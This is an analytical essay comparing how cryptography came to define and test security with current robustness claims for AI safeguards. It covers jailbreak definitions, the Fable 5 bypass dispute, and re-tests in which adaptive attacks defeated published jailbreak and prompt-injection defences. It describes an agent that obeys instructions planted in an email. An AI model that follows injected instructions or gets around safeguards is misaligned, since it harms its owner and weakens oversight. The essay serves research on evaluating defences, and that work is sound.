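# What the history of cryptography suggests about making defensible robustness claims for AI

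## What a robustness claim consists of

A robustness claim is a statement, accompanied by evidence, that a system keeps a named property against a named kind of attacker. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, make such claims when they publish statements about how well their safeguards stop the models from giving harmful help. Cryptography, the study of how to protect information from people who want to read, forge or alter it, has faced a comparable problem. For most of its history, a cipher counted as good until somebody broke it. During the twentieth century, cryptographers gradually replaced that standard with written definitions of security, explicit assumptions about the attacker, mathematical proofs where they could get them and public contests where they could not. The comparison with AI depends on whether "the safeguard was broken" can be defined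 precisely enough for people to test a claim, compare it with another and withdraw it when it fails.

When a cryptographer states that a cipher has 128-bit security, a reader who knows the conventions learns roughly how much work a break would take. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026, that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a method that very broadly bypasses the model's safeguards. A reader learns from this that some people had looked for such a method and not found one, but has to piece together from other documents how hard they looked and what exactly would have counted as finding one.

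### Ciphers, keys and cryptanalysis

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message (the plaintext) into scrambled text (the ciphertext) and back. It uses a key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share and keep secret. Cryptanalysis means recovering the message or the key without being given the key.

The crudest attack on a cipher is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. When cryptographers say a cipher has n-bit security, they mean that the best attack they know of takes about 2^n operations.

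Cryptographers also use a very low threshold for calling a cipher "broken". Nicholas Carlini, a researcher then at Google DeepMind who is known for defeating other people's AI defences, explained the convention in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. If somebody found a way to recover the key in 2^127 steps, the attack would be only twice as fast as trying every key and still hopeless in practice, yet cryptographers would call the cipher broken and start looking for a replacement. They reason that attacks only get better. This convention warns users long before anyone can read their messages.

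### The safeguards of a language model

A developer trains an LLM on a very large body of text, then adjusts it with examples and ratings until it works as an assistant. The model can explain, translate, write programs and, as an agent, operate other software. Many of these skills are dual use. For example, a model that can help a company find and fix flaws in its code can also help an attacker find the same flaws.

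Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the usual layers of protection. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, filter its inputs and outputs. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, and Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for this purpose. The filters can also have several stages. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026), a detector that takes little compute reads that model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model, whose output helps determine whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, an older, weaker model answers instead on most interfaces.

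A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past these layers. The attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer has decided not to give. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose owner asks it to summarise the unread messages in an inbox. Anyone can email that inbox, and an email may contain instructions. If the agent obeys them as though they came from its owner, the sender has taken control of it.

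### The five parts

A full robustness claim specifies the system it covers, the attacker it assumes, the event that counts as a break, the margin between what the attacker can do and what a break would require, and the evidence for all this. Cryptographers can shorten most of this to "128-bit security" because convention supplies the details. Very little such convention exists yet for "no universal jailbreak".

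A robustness claim applies to a particular system. AES-128 is a published specification, so it is the same function in a bank as in a phone, and it will be the same next year. Fable 5 is a model surrounded by classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic keeps changing. The company trained a new classifier between 12 and 30 June 2026, so the pre-launch tests covered a setup that customers no longer use. The claim also depends on what counts as part of the system. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 sessions as candidate breaks. Four of them ended in a working exploit, but in each case a weaker model had supplied part of the work. Anthropic did not count these as defeats of the safeguards, which is reasonable if the claim covers only Fable 5.1. A customer worried about what an attacker can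 do with every tool on the market might want a broader claim.

Cryptography has standard descriptions of attackers. David Evans (2019) broke an attacker down into goals, information, actions and resources in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a lecture at a security summer school. In a chosen-plaintext attack, for example, the attacker wants to learn the key and can encrypt any message, but cannot see inside the encryption function. Fable 5's attackers were whoever happened to test it: the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms, Anthropic's own staff and the participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The list is respectable, but a reader still can't tell how closely these testers resemble a criminal group with a year to work on an attack.

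The two claims differ most in the event. Anyone who says they have recovered a cipher's key can prove it by decrypting a message. Anthropic alone has used "universal jailbreak" in several senses. An earlier bounty programme, which offered up to $25,000 for one, defined it as a vulnerability that consistently bypasses the model's safety measures across many topics. A footnote to the Fable 5 launch post of 9 June defined it as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Three days later, a company statement referred to unblocking "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A technique that unlocked most hacking tasks but nothing in biology would meet this last definition and arguably fail the other two. By September the event had changed again, and the headline claim for Fable 5.1 was that there was no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak.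 Anthropic's example of one is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might not qualify.

The June statement came out of a dispute over a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could find the same flaws. Two weeks later CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the severity of the finding as still contested. The claim "no universal jailbreak" remained true on Anthropic's definition, while the government treated the safeguards as broken. More testing could not have settled the dispute, because the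 two sides had never agreed on what would count as breaking the safeguards. When the controls were lifted on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity objectively.

Carlini estimates in an interview that a determined nation could perform around 2^80 operations, so a cipher with 128-bit security has a safety margin of a factor of 2^48, or about 280 trillion. No similar figure exists for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a simple offensive task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reported that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but the test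 compares two models on easy tasks and doesn't measure how much effort a universal jailbreak would take. The bug bounty's more than 1,000 hours don't measure this either, only how long one set of people failed. According to the launch post, AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial window.

The evidence for the two claims is more similar than an outsider would expect. There is no general proof that AES is secure. Some parts of cryptography rest on a single stated assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, and a proof shows that the system is secure if the assumption holds. Ciphers like AES have no such proof. Carlini described how, over decades, designers proposed something sensible, others attacked it, and the designers changed whatever had failed. Cryptographers can prove that particular known families of attack will not work against the resulting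 ciphers. Beyond that, the case for AES is that the best people in the field have tried to break it for some 25 years and failed.

The robustness claims for AES and Fable 5 both rest on failed attacks. Fable 5's bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. This is the same kind of evidence that supports AES, but it is newer, there is less of it, and it accumulates badly. Twenty-five years of failed attacks on AES all support one conclusion because everyone attacked the same function and agreed on what would count as a break. When safeguards change from month to month and the definition of a break changes with them, last year's failed attacks are weak evidence for this year's claim.

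### "Crypto pre-Shannon"

The comparison between AI robustness and cryptography is older than the safeguards on chatbots. It came out of research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which an attacker can fool with small changes to the pixels. In the 2021 slides *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini asked whether this research was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and answered that it was probably further back: "We are crypto pre-Shannon." Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. Carlini's line directly follows a series of images marked with their distortion, a measure of how much the pixels differ from the original, which suggests that the complaint was about definitions. Researchers had agreed to call an attack legitimate if the distortion was small, but distortion is a poor guide to whether a person would still see the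 same picture. Carlini's other reasons were that attacks succeeded at a very high rate and that the classifiers also failed on ordinary changes in their data, with no attacker involved.

Carlini must have been using the phrase for some time, because Evans had already credited it to him in August 2019. In a lecture, Evans listed cryptography's standard attackers and security goals and asked whether machine learning could get to attacker models that precise, and whether anyone could then prove strong security against them. He called the current state "pre-Shannon." The lecture also illustrates why. If a break means any small change to a picture that changes its label, then every classifier that gives more than one answer can be broken near the border between two answers. If a break means a small change that produces a wrong label, then somebody has to know the right label for every possible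 picture, and anyone who could know that would not need the classifier. Chatbots have much the same problem, because somebody has to know which answers are harmless.

Seven years after Evans's lecture, Villa and colleagues still start from the missing definitions. They note that early modern ciphers rested on heuristic arguments and that people considered them secure until a new attack came along. They see AI in a similar position and propose to apply cryptography's method to it, including formal games. They separate safety, which concerns harm that arises without an attacker, from security, which concerns harm that someone is trying to cause. For any AI system, they ask for one statement of how it should behave when no one is attacking it and another of what it must not do under attack. They advise designers to split a broad goal such as "helpful and harmless" into separate criteria, meet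 each with its own component, and prove that the combination holds.

This partly answers Evans. The paper lists precisely what an attacker may see and tamper with, from the training data to the finished model. To define when the attacker wins, it assumes a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, but it concedes that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for general-purpose systems. The proposal therefore provides the form of a claim but leaves its most disputed part, the rule for acceptable outputs, for others to define.

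### Built for security, built for use

Carlini raised a more basic doubt about the comparison in the interview. He thought the long cycle of attack and repair that produced AES might also work for machine learning, even if nobody could explain why the resulting system resisted attack. But he expected it to be harder, because people want a model to be useful first and hard to attack second, whereas all they want from a cipher is resistance to attack. The components of a cipher are also much simpler to analyse. He added that analogies between fields are always risky, since the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

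Besides keeping messages secret, a cipher must run quickly and decrypt to the original message. These requirements can be stated in a sentence and don't fundamentally conflict with secrecy. An AI assistant's usefulness can't be specified so briefly, and it constantly conflicts with robustness. A model that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but useless. Dual use worsens the conflict. A list of flaws in a program helps its owner fix them but could also help an attacker exploit them, whereas recovering a cipher's key is a break no matter who does it.

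Making a model more robust usually means refusing more legitimate work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, more than 95% of sessions ran without the classifiers intervening. The classifier added after the June dispute blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Any developer can block more attacks by refusing more innocent requests, so a robustness claim about a model is hard to judge unless it also reports how much legitimate work the safeguards refuse.

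## Ciphers that were trusted and then broken

A robustness claim can be untrustworthy even when it clearly defines a break. People relied on insecure ciphers for centuries, although everyone knew what breaking one meant. The problems were in the security margins claimed for these ciphers and the evidence behind the claims.

### The Vigenère cipher

The simplest ciphers shift every letter of a message by the same number of places in the alphabet. They are easy to break because some letters are more common than others. If X is the most frequent letter in a long English ciphertext, it probably stands for e.

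The Vigenère cipher, which Giovan Battista Bellaso described in 1553 and later writers credited to Blaise de Vigenère, varies the shift with a keyword. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the message to the matching letter of the keyword, and subtracts 26 if the sum is more than 25. The keyword BERLIN shifts the first six letters by 1, 4, 17, 11, 8 and 13 places, then repeats. "Tell the" becomes UICW BUF. The two e's become I and F, while U stands for t in one place and h in another, so a simple count of letters no longer reveals the message. There are also about 309 million possible six-letter keywords, and a clerk who tried one a minute, day and night, would need almost 600 years to try them all.

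In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski, a retired Prussian major, published a general way to break ciphers that use a repeating keyword. He noticed that the repeating keyword leaves repetitions in the ciphertext. Western Connecticut State University's *Section 4.3 Nineteenth Century Revelations*, a teaching text with translated excerpts from Kasiski's book, uses the keyword BERLIN to encrypt a message that mentions both an eastern and a western front. The letters "sternfront" line up with the same part of the keyword both times, so they produce the same ciphertext, FUIIYNEPRK, in two places 54 letters apart. The keyword must have repeated a whole number of times over that distance, so its length must divide 54. The word "the" appears as ULV in two places 18 letters apart, and as BUF in two places 102 letters apart. The only numbers above 1 that divide 54, 18 and 102 are 2, 3 and 6. Very short keywords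 are unlikely, so six is the best guess.

Some repetitions are accidents. Michigan Tech gives the example of the keyword ION, which turns "the" into BVR but can also turn "nij" into BVR when "nij" lines up with the keyword's second letter. The analyst therefore collects many repetitions, trusts the long ones more, and looks for a factor that most of the distances between them share. The method also needs enough text. In another Michigan Tech example, encrypting "Michigan Technological University" with the keyword BOY produced no repeated fragments, so there were no distances to measure.

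Once the analyst knows the key length, the rest is fairly easy. If the analyst writes the ciphertext in rows of six, every letter in a given column has been shifted by the same amount. That leaves six simple ciphers with 26 possible shifts each, or 156 possibilities to check instead of 309 million. In the first column of the BERLIN message, the most common letter is U, which appears seven times. Guessing that U stands for e gives Q as the first letter of the keyword, which is wrong. Kasiski avoided this mistake by comparing several frequent letters at once. If the key letter is B, then U, S and F stand for t, r and e, which are all common letters, whereas Q would make S and F stand for c and p, which are less common.

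The attack did little to damage the cipher's reputation. According to von zur Gathen (2015), the cipher remained popular, and people who had never heard of Kasiski kept reinventing it. Cook, in *Using cryptography broken 50 years ago*, quotes an account of its wide use up to the First World War. In 1917 *Scientific American* still called it "impossible of translation". Christensen (2019) recounts in *Cryptanalysis of the Vigenère Cipher* that Kasiski, disappointed by the lack of interest, gave up on the subject and took up archaeology.

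People had read such messages before 1863. The mathematician Charles Babbage used much the same method from about 1846 and solved a public challenge in 1854, but never published how. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, thought the skill was older still. He reasoned that a codebreaker as talented as the seventeenth-century Italian Cospi had very probably been able to read systems already in print for half a century. A codebreaker who can read other people's letters has good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a published break was poor evidence that nobody could read these ciphers.

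Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, was astonished that French professors were recommending ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He told of a telegram in cipher that reached the war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and the son had the text in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the misplaced confidence partly on authors' exaggerated claims and partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that he wanted officers to learn to break ciphers so that they would stop making the mistakes that give keys away.

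### The Merkle–Hellman knapsack

By the 1970s designers could build a cipher on a mathematical problem that nobody knew how to solve quickly, which was a better argument for its security than the lack of a reported break. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) proposed that two people could agree on a secret key over an open line, with it being computationally infeasible for an eavesdropper to work out the key. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only its owner can decrypt.

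Merkle and Hellman based their cipher on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly despite decades of effort. The intended recipient also has to solve the puzzle, so Merkle and Hellman started from an easy one and disguised it.

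A toy version has the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14. Each number is larger than all the earlier ones put together, which makes it easy to work out which numbers add up to a given total. A total of 23 must include 14, because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. The remaining 9 must include 7, because 2 and 3 add up to only 5, and that leaves 2. The owner disguises the list by multiplying each number by 12 and keeping the remainder after division by 31, which gives the public list 24, 5, 22, 13. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmitting the sum, 59. The owner multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and takes the remainder after division by 31 to get 23, which is easy to split using the secret list.

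A real key had about 100 numbers of around 200 bits each. Odlyzko explains in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that 100 seemed enough because the best known method for solving a general knapsack of n numbers takes about 2^(n/2) operations, or 2^50 when n is 100. At that size, the system could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main public-key rival.

In the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced an attack that let an outsider read messages about as fast as the owner. It exploits a trace that the disguise leaves behind. In the toy example, multiplying any public number by 13 gives a multiple of 31 plus a small secret number:

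- 13 × 24 = 10 × 31 + 2
- 13 × 5 = 2 × 31 + 3
- 13 × 22 = 9 × 31 + 7
- 13 × 13 = 5 × 31 + 14

The fractions 10/24, 2/5, 9/22 and 5/13 must therefore all lie close to 13/31. In a real key, the fractions that belong to the smallest secret numbers agree with the true ratio to within about 2^-300. Very few sets of fractions agree this closely, so the public numbers almost determine the answer. Shamir realised that five of these fractions were enough, and that a recent theorem by Hendrik Lenstra allowed the search to finish in a time that grows only as a power of the key size. The attacker does not need to find the owner's 12 and 31, because infinitely many other pairs of numbers also turn the public list back into an easy one.

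NP-completeness was much weaker evidence for the security of Merkle–Hellman than it seemed. It concerns the worst cases of a problem, but Merkle–Hellman keys are special cases with a hidden easy structure, which the owner needs in order to decrypt messages. A theorem by Gilles Brassard had already suggested that breaking the system was probably easier than solving knapsacks in general. Odlyzko recalls that experts were suspicious from the start and that several other knapsack systems were broken in the late 1970s.

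But the reassuring results also came from serious researchers. Before he broke the Merkle–Hellman system, Shamir argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor in one of its keys was as hard as solving general knapsacks.

A longer key wouldn't have saved the knapsack cipher. Lagarias analysed a variant of Shamir's attack and proved that, for systems of a given efficiency, the share of keys that might escape it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the list of numbers in the key. More elaborate ways of disguising the easy list did little better. Ernest Brickell broke the version that repeated the multiplication several times, and other attacks worked on many knapsacks without assuming any hidden easy list. *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985) described a design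 by Benny Chor and Ron Rivest that avoided the usual easy list, and Odlyzko counted it among the few survivors. Serge Vaudenay broke it in 1998 at the key sizes its designers had proposed.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that people distrusted most turned out to be very well made. IBM developed DES in the early 1970s from its earlier cipher, Lucifer. The US National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data, and adopted DES in 1977 after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and codemaking agency.

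Anyone could read the full DES algorithm. It scrambles a 64-bit block of data in 16 rounds, using eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. But neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the tables' values, and critics worried that the NSA had planted a weakness only it could use. They also objected to the 56-bit key, since versions of Lucifer had used keys of up to 128 bits. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in a day. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. It also reported that the NSA had certified DES free of any mathematical weakness the agency knew of, which was unlikely to satisfy anyone who already suspected the NSA.

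About a decade later, Eli Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker chooses two messages that differ in particular bits, gets the target to encrypt both, and studies how the ciphertexts differ. DES mixes in the key by flipping certain bits of the data. It flips the same bits in both messages, so this step doesn't change the difference between them, whatever the key is. Only the S-boxes change the difference in ways that are hard to predict.

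The numbers in the S-boxes therefore matter a great deal. For any given input difference, an S-box has 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even S-box would send two pairs to each. If an S-box sends 20 of the 32 pairs to the same output difference, the attacker can usually predict that difference. By chaining these predictions through successive rounds, the attacker can learn enough about the last round to test guesses at its key bits.

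Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well, and that small changes to its design made it much weaker. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. In theory, that is better than trying up to 2^56 keys, but hardly anyone could get a target to encrypt so many messages. The best-known 128-bit version of Lucifer was far weaker against this kind of attack than DES, despite its much longer key. For about half of its keys, an attacker needed only 2^36 chosen messages.

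In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained why the cipher held up well against differential cryptanalysis. IBM had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of its rules was that, for any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, no more than eight of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept these rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. The main weakness of DES was its short key, as critics had argued from the beginning, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key by brute force.

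### A secret cipher in mobile phones

Outsiders could examine DES, but the designers of A5/1, the cipher that protected calls on the GSM mobile phone network, tried to keep the whole algorithm secret. They developed it in 1987. Its general design leaked in 1994, and Marc Briceno reconstructed the rest from a handset in 1999, when the cipher protected the calls of about 130 million people.

A5/1 generates a stream of bits from three registers, which hold 64 bits in total, and combines that stream with the digitised speech. Its key is nominally 64 bits long, but networks set ten of those bits to zero. In 2000 Alex Biryukov, Shamir and David Wagner showed that an attacker with the cipher's output from two minutes of a call could recover the key in about a second on a personal computer. The attacker first had to do a very large one-off computation and store the results. Ian Goldberg and Wagner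 broke the weaker export version, A5/2, in the same month that its details came out.

Secrecy had delayed this work by about a decade, during which manufacturers built the cipher into millions of phones. Intelligence agencies may have broken it much earlier, and GSM's customers could not have inferred from the absence of public attacks whether they had. The companies behind the DVD had a similar experience with their Content Scramble System, which was introduced around 1996 and broken in 1999.

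### Recurring errors

An old mistake is to judge a cipher's strength by its number of possible keys. That number only sets an upper limit on the attacker's work, and shortcuts can reduce the work enormously. IBM's New Data Seal, a 1975 relative of DES, had a 2,048-bit key. Two years later Edna Grossman and Bryant Tuckerman showed how to recover the key with at most 4,096 chosen messages, because every round of the cipher did the same thing. CMEA, a cipher for American mobile phones, had a 64-bit key, but in 1997 cryptographers showed that its effective strength was between 24 and 32 bits.

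A subtler error is to test a cipher only against attacks its designers already know. The choice of 100 numbers for a Merkle–Hellman key rested on a sensible calculation about the best attack then available, but it gave no protection once Shamir found a different one. The Japanese company NTT published FEAL in 1987 as a faster alternative to DES, with four rounds. After others attacked it, the designers moved to eight rounds and eventually recommended 32. Differential cryptanalysis breaks the four-round version with eight chosen messages and still works, at least in theory, against 31 rounds. Even the designers of DES seem to have made this error. They prepared for differential cryptanalysis, but a different technique that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 breaks DES with only about 2^43 messages, which the attacker does not have to choose.

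This is also the main reason to be careful with the roughly 100,000 failed attempts in the Fable 5 bug bounty. They are evidence about the methods people tried. If most participants tried variations on the same few ideas, the later failures added very little evidence beyond the first thousand.

Finally, designers and their sponsors vouched for their own work. In 1902 a retired French colonel, Émile Myszkowski, published a book about a cipher he had invented and called it *Cryptographie indéchiffrable* ("Indecipherable Cryptography"), but the cipher could be broken. Even inventors who aren't tempted to exaggerate are badly placed to notice what they have overlooked, and in GSM's case secrecy kept away other people who might have noticed.

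DES complicates this because its designers were right about the S-boxes, and for better reasons than any outsider could have given. But a user in 1977 had no way to know that, because the NSA would have published the same kind of unexplained numbers and offered the same assurance whether it had strengthened the S-boxes or sabotaged them.

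## AI defences that failed under stronger attacks

The designers of FEAL and the Merkle–Hellman knapsack judged their ciphers by the attacks they knew. AI researchers have repeated this mistake many times since 2017. They publish their defences and others publish re-tests, so the failures are fairly easy to count.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The early part of this record concerns adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that fool image classifiers. Researchers had defined the problem precisely. For example, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures, a common rule let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 256. A defence's score was the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

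By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to label altered images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Against attacks aimed at the particular detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple data. One of the ten caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker didn't know it was there. Attackers who did know succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than they would have without a detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences in them.

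In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from papers accepted to the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The new attacks defeated six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The results came out about three months before the conference.

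One defence had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, which stronger attacks reduced to 9%. Another fell from 32.8% to zero. Its designers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. A third fell from a reported 80% to 30%. It combined a new way of encoding pixels with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered images until it labels them correctly. Adversarial training alone achieved 47%, so the combination was less robust.

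Seven of the nine defences made the standard attacks fail by disrupting a calculation those attacks depended on, but altered images that could fool the classifier still existed.

### The 2019 guidelines

In response to such failures, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out how to test a defence. Researchers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so that an experiment could prove the claim wrong. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a small secret, like a cipher's key, but only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Above all, researchers should use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The paper describes tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

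They also put limits on attackers. Someone who beats a defence by altering images more than its designers allowed may have learned something useful, but has not broken the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The increase began before the guidelines appeared, so they can't explain all of it. Designers also shared their code more often. Only four of the defences in the 2018 re-test had come with complete source code, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defence they studied.

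Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, all from leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. When Tramèr and colleagues sent them the results, all but one team agreed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team never replied. So most researchers had adopted the recommended type of test within about three years, but they still weren't trying hard enough to break their own work.

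### Language models

When researchers began building defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, many went back to testing with old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) called the testing of LLM defences "strictly worse" than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier. They re-tested twelve defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

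Stronger attacks raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a form of training against jailbreaks, failed in every case. MELON relies partly on a check that the attacker doesn't know about. Attacks on one model protected by MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did, so most of MELON's limited protection depended on secrecy.

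The table gives results for prompt injection against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. The "fixed attack" comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
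| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as with no defence. The median successful adaptive attack on Gemini took only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

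Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack had tried, the people collectively succeeded on all 29 and the automated attack on 69%. Yet most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, with MELON protecting a version of Gemini, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. A developer could accurately report that result as either a 0.4% attack success rate or a broken defence.

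These counts don't show what share of all AI defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and Carlini is an author of all the main re-tests from 2017 to 2025. Other researchers have found similar results, though. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises, bypassed all eight defences it tested more than half the time. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is not always so large. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another model.

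### What a fixed set of attacks measures

A robustness claim covers every attack that the assumed attacker could carry out, but a benchmark tests only a small part of them. The claim depends on the most successful of all these attacks, which the benchmark may not include. The highest success rate in the benchmark is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and it gives no indication of how much higher the true figure is.

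Results for GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, show how uninformative the lower bound can be. With no added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive attack 75% of the time. The fixed attack still scored 0% when Nasr and colleagues added each of the seven defences in the table, so the designers of any of these defences could have reported a perfect result. The fixed attack also couldn't distinguish a defence that helped from one that did nothing. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting reduced the success rate to 47%, while PromptGuard left it at 75%.

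Fixed sets of attacks also get easier to resist over time. Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to resist it, so a low score may mean only that they have done so. Even so, Jain, Hartmann and Li note in *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026) that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected beforehand.

Testing against more attacks helps, but the average success rate can understate the risk, because an attacker would choose the attack that works best. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), ran thirteen published jailbreak attacks against ten models from 2023 to 2025. The average success rate was 59.2% against GPT-3.5 and 16.8% against the newer o1-mini, but the highest success rate for any attack was 95% against GPT-3.5 and still 68.5% against o1-mini. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average was 23.2% and the highest was 79.5%. Newer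 models weren't always better even on average, since Qwen3-235B, from 2025, did slightly worse than GPT-3.5.

Xu and colleagues also compared five defences. Circuit Breakers did well, cutting the success rate of one of the stronger attacks by about 90%. Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% failure rate for the same defence, but their attack learned from the defended model's feedback, whereas Xu and colleagues used general-purpose attacks from earlier papers. The top performer, Hidden State Guard, looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity and stopped nearly all attempts by most of the attacks. Its score deserves the same suspicion as MetaSecAlign's original 2%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such defences still need testing against attacks designed with them in mind, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) lists several related defences that failed such tests.

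Two researchers who run the same attacks can report different success rates if they use different judges to decide which answers are harmful. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human ones. The best automated judge, which combined several AI agents, produced an overall success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, while a simple yes-or-no judge was off by 11.66 points. A modest difference between two published success rates may therefore come from the choice of judge.

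### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

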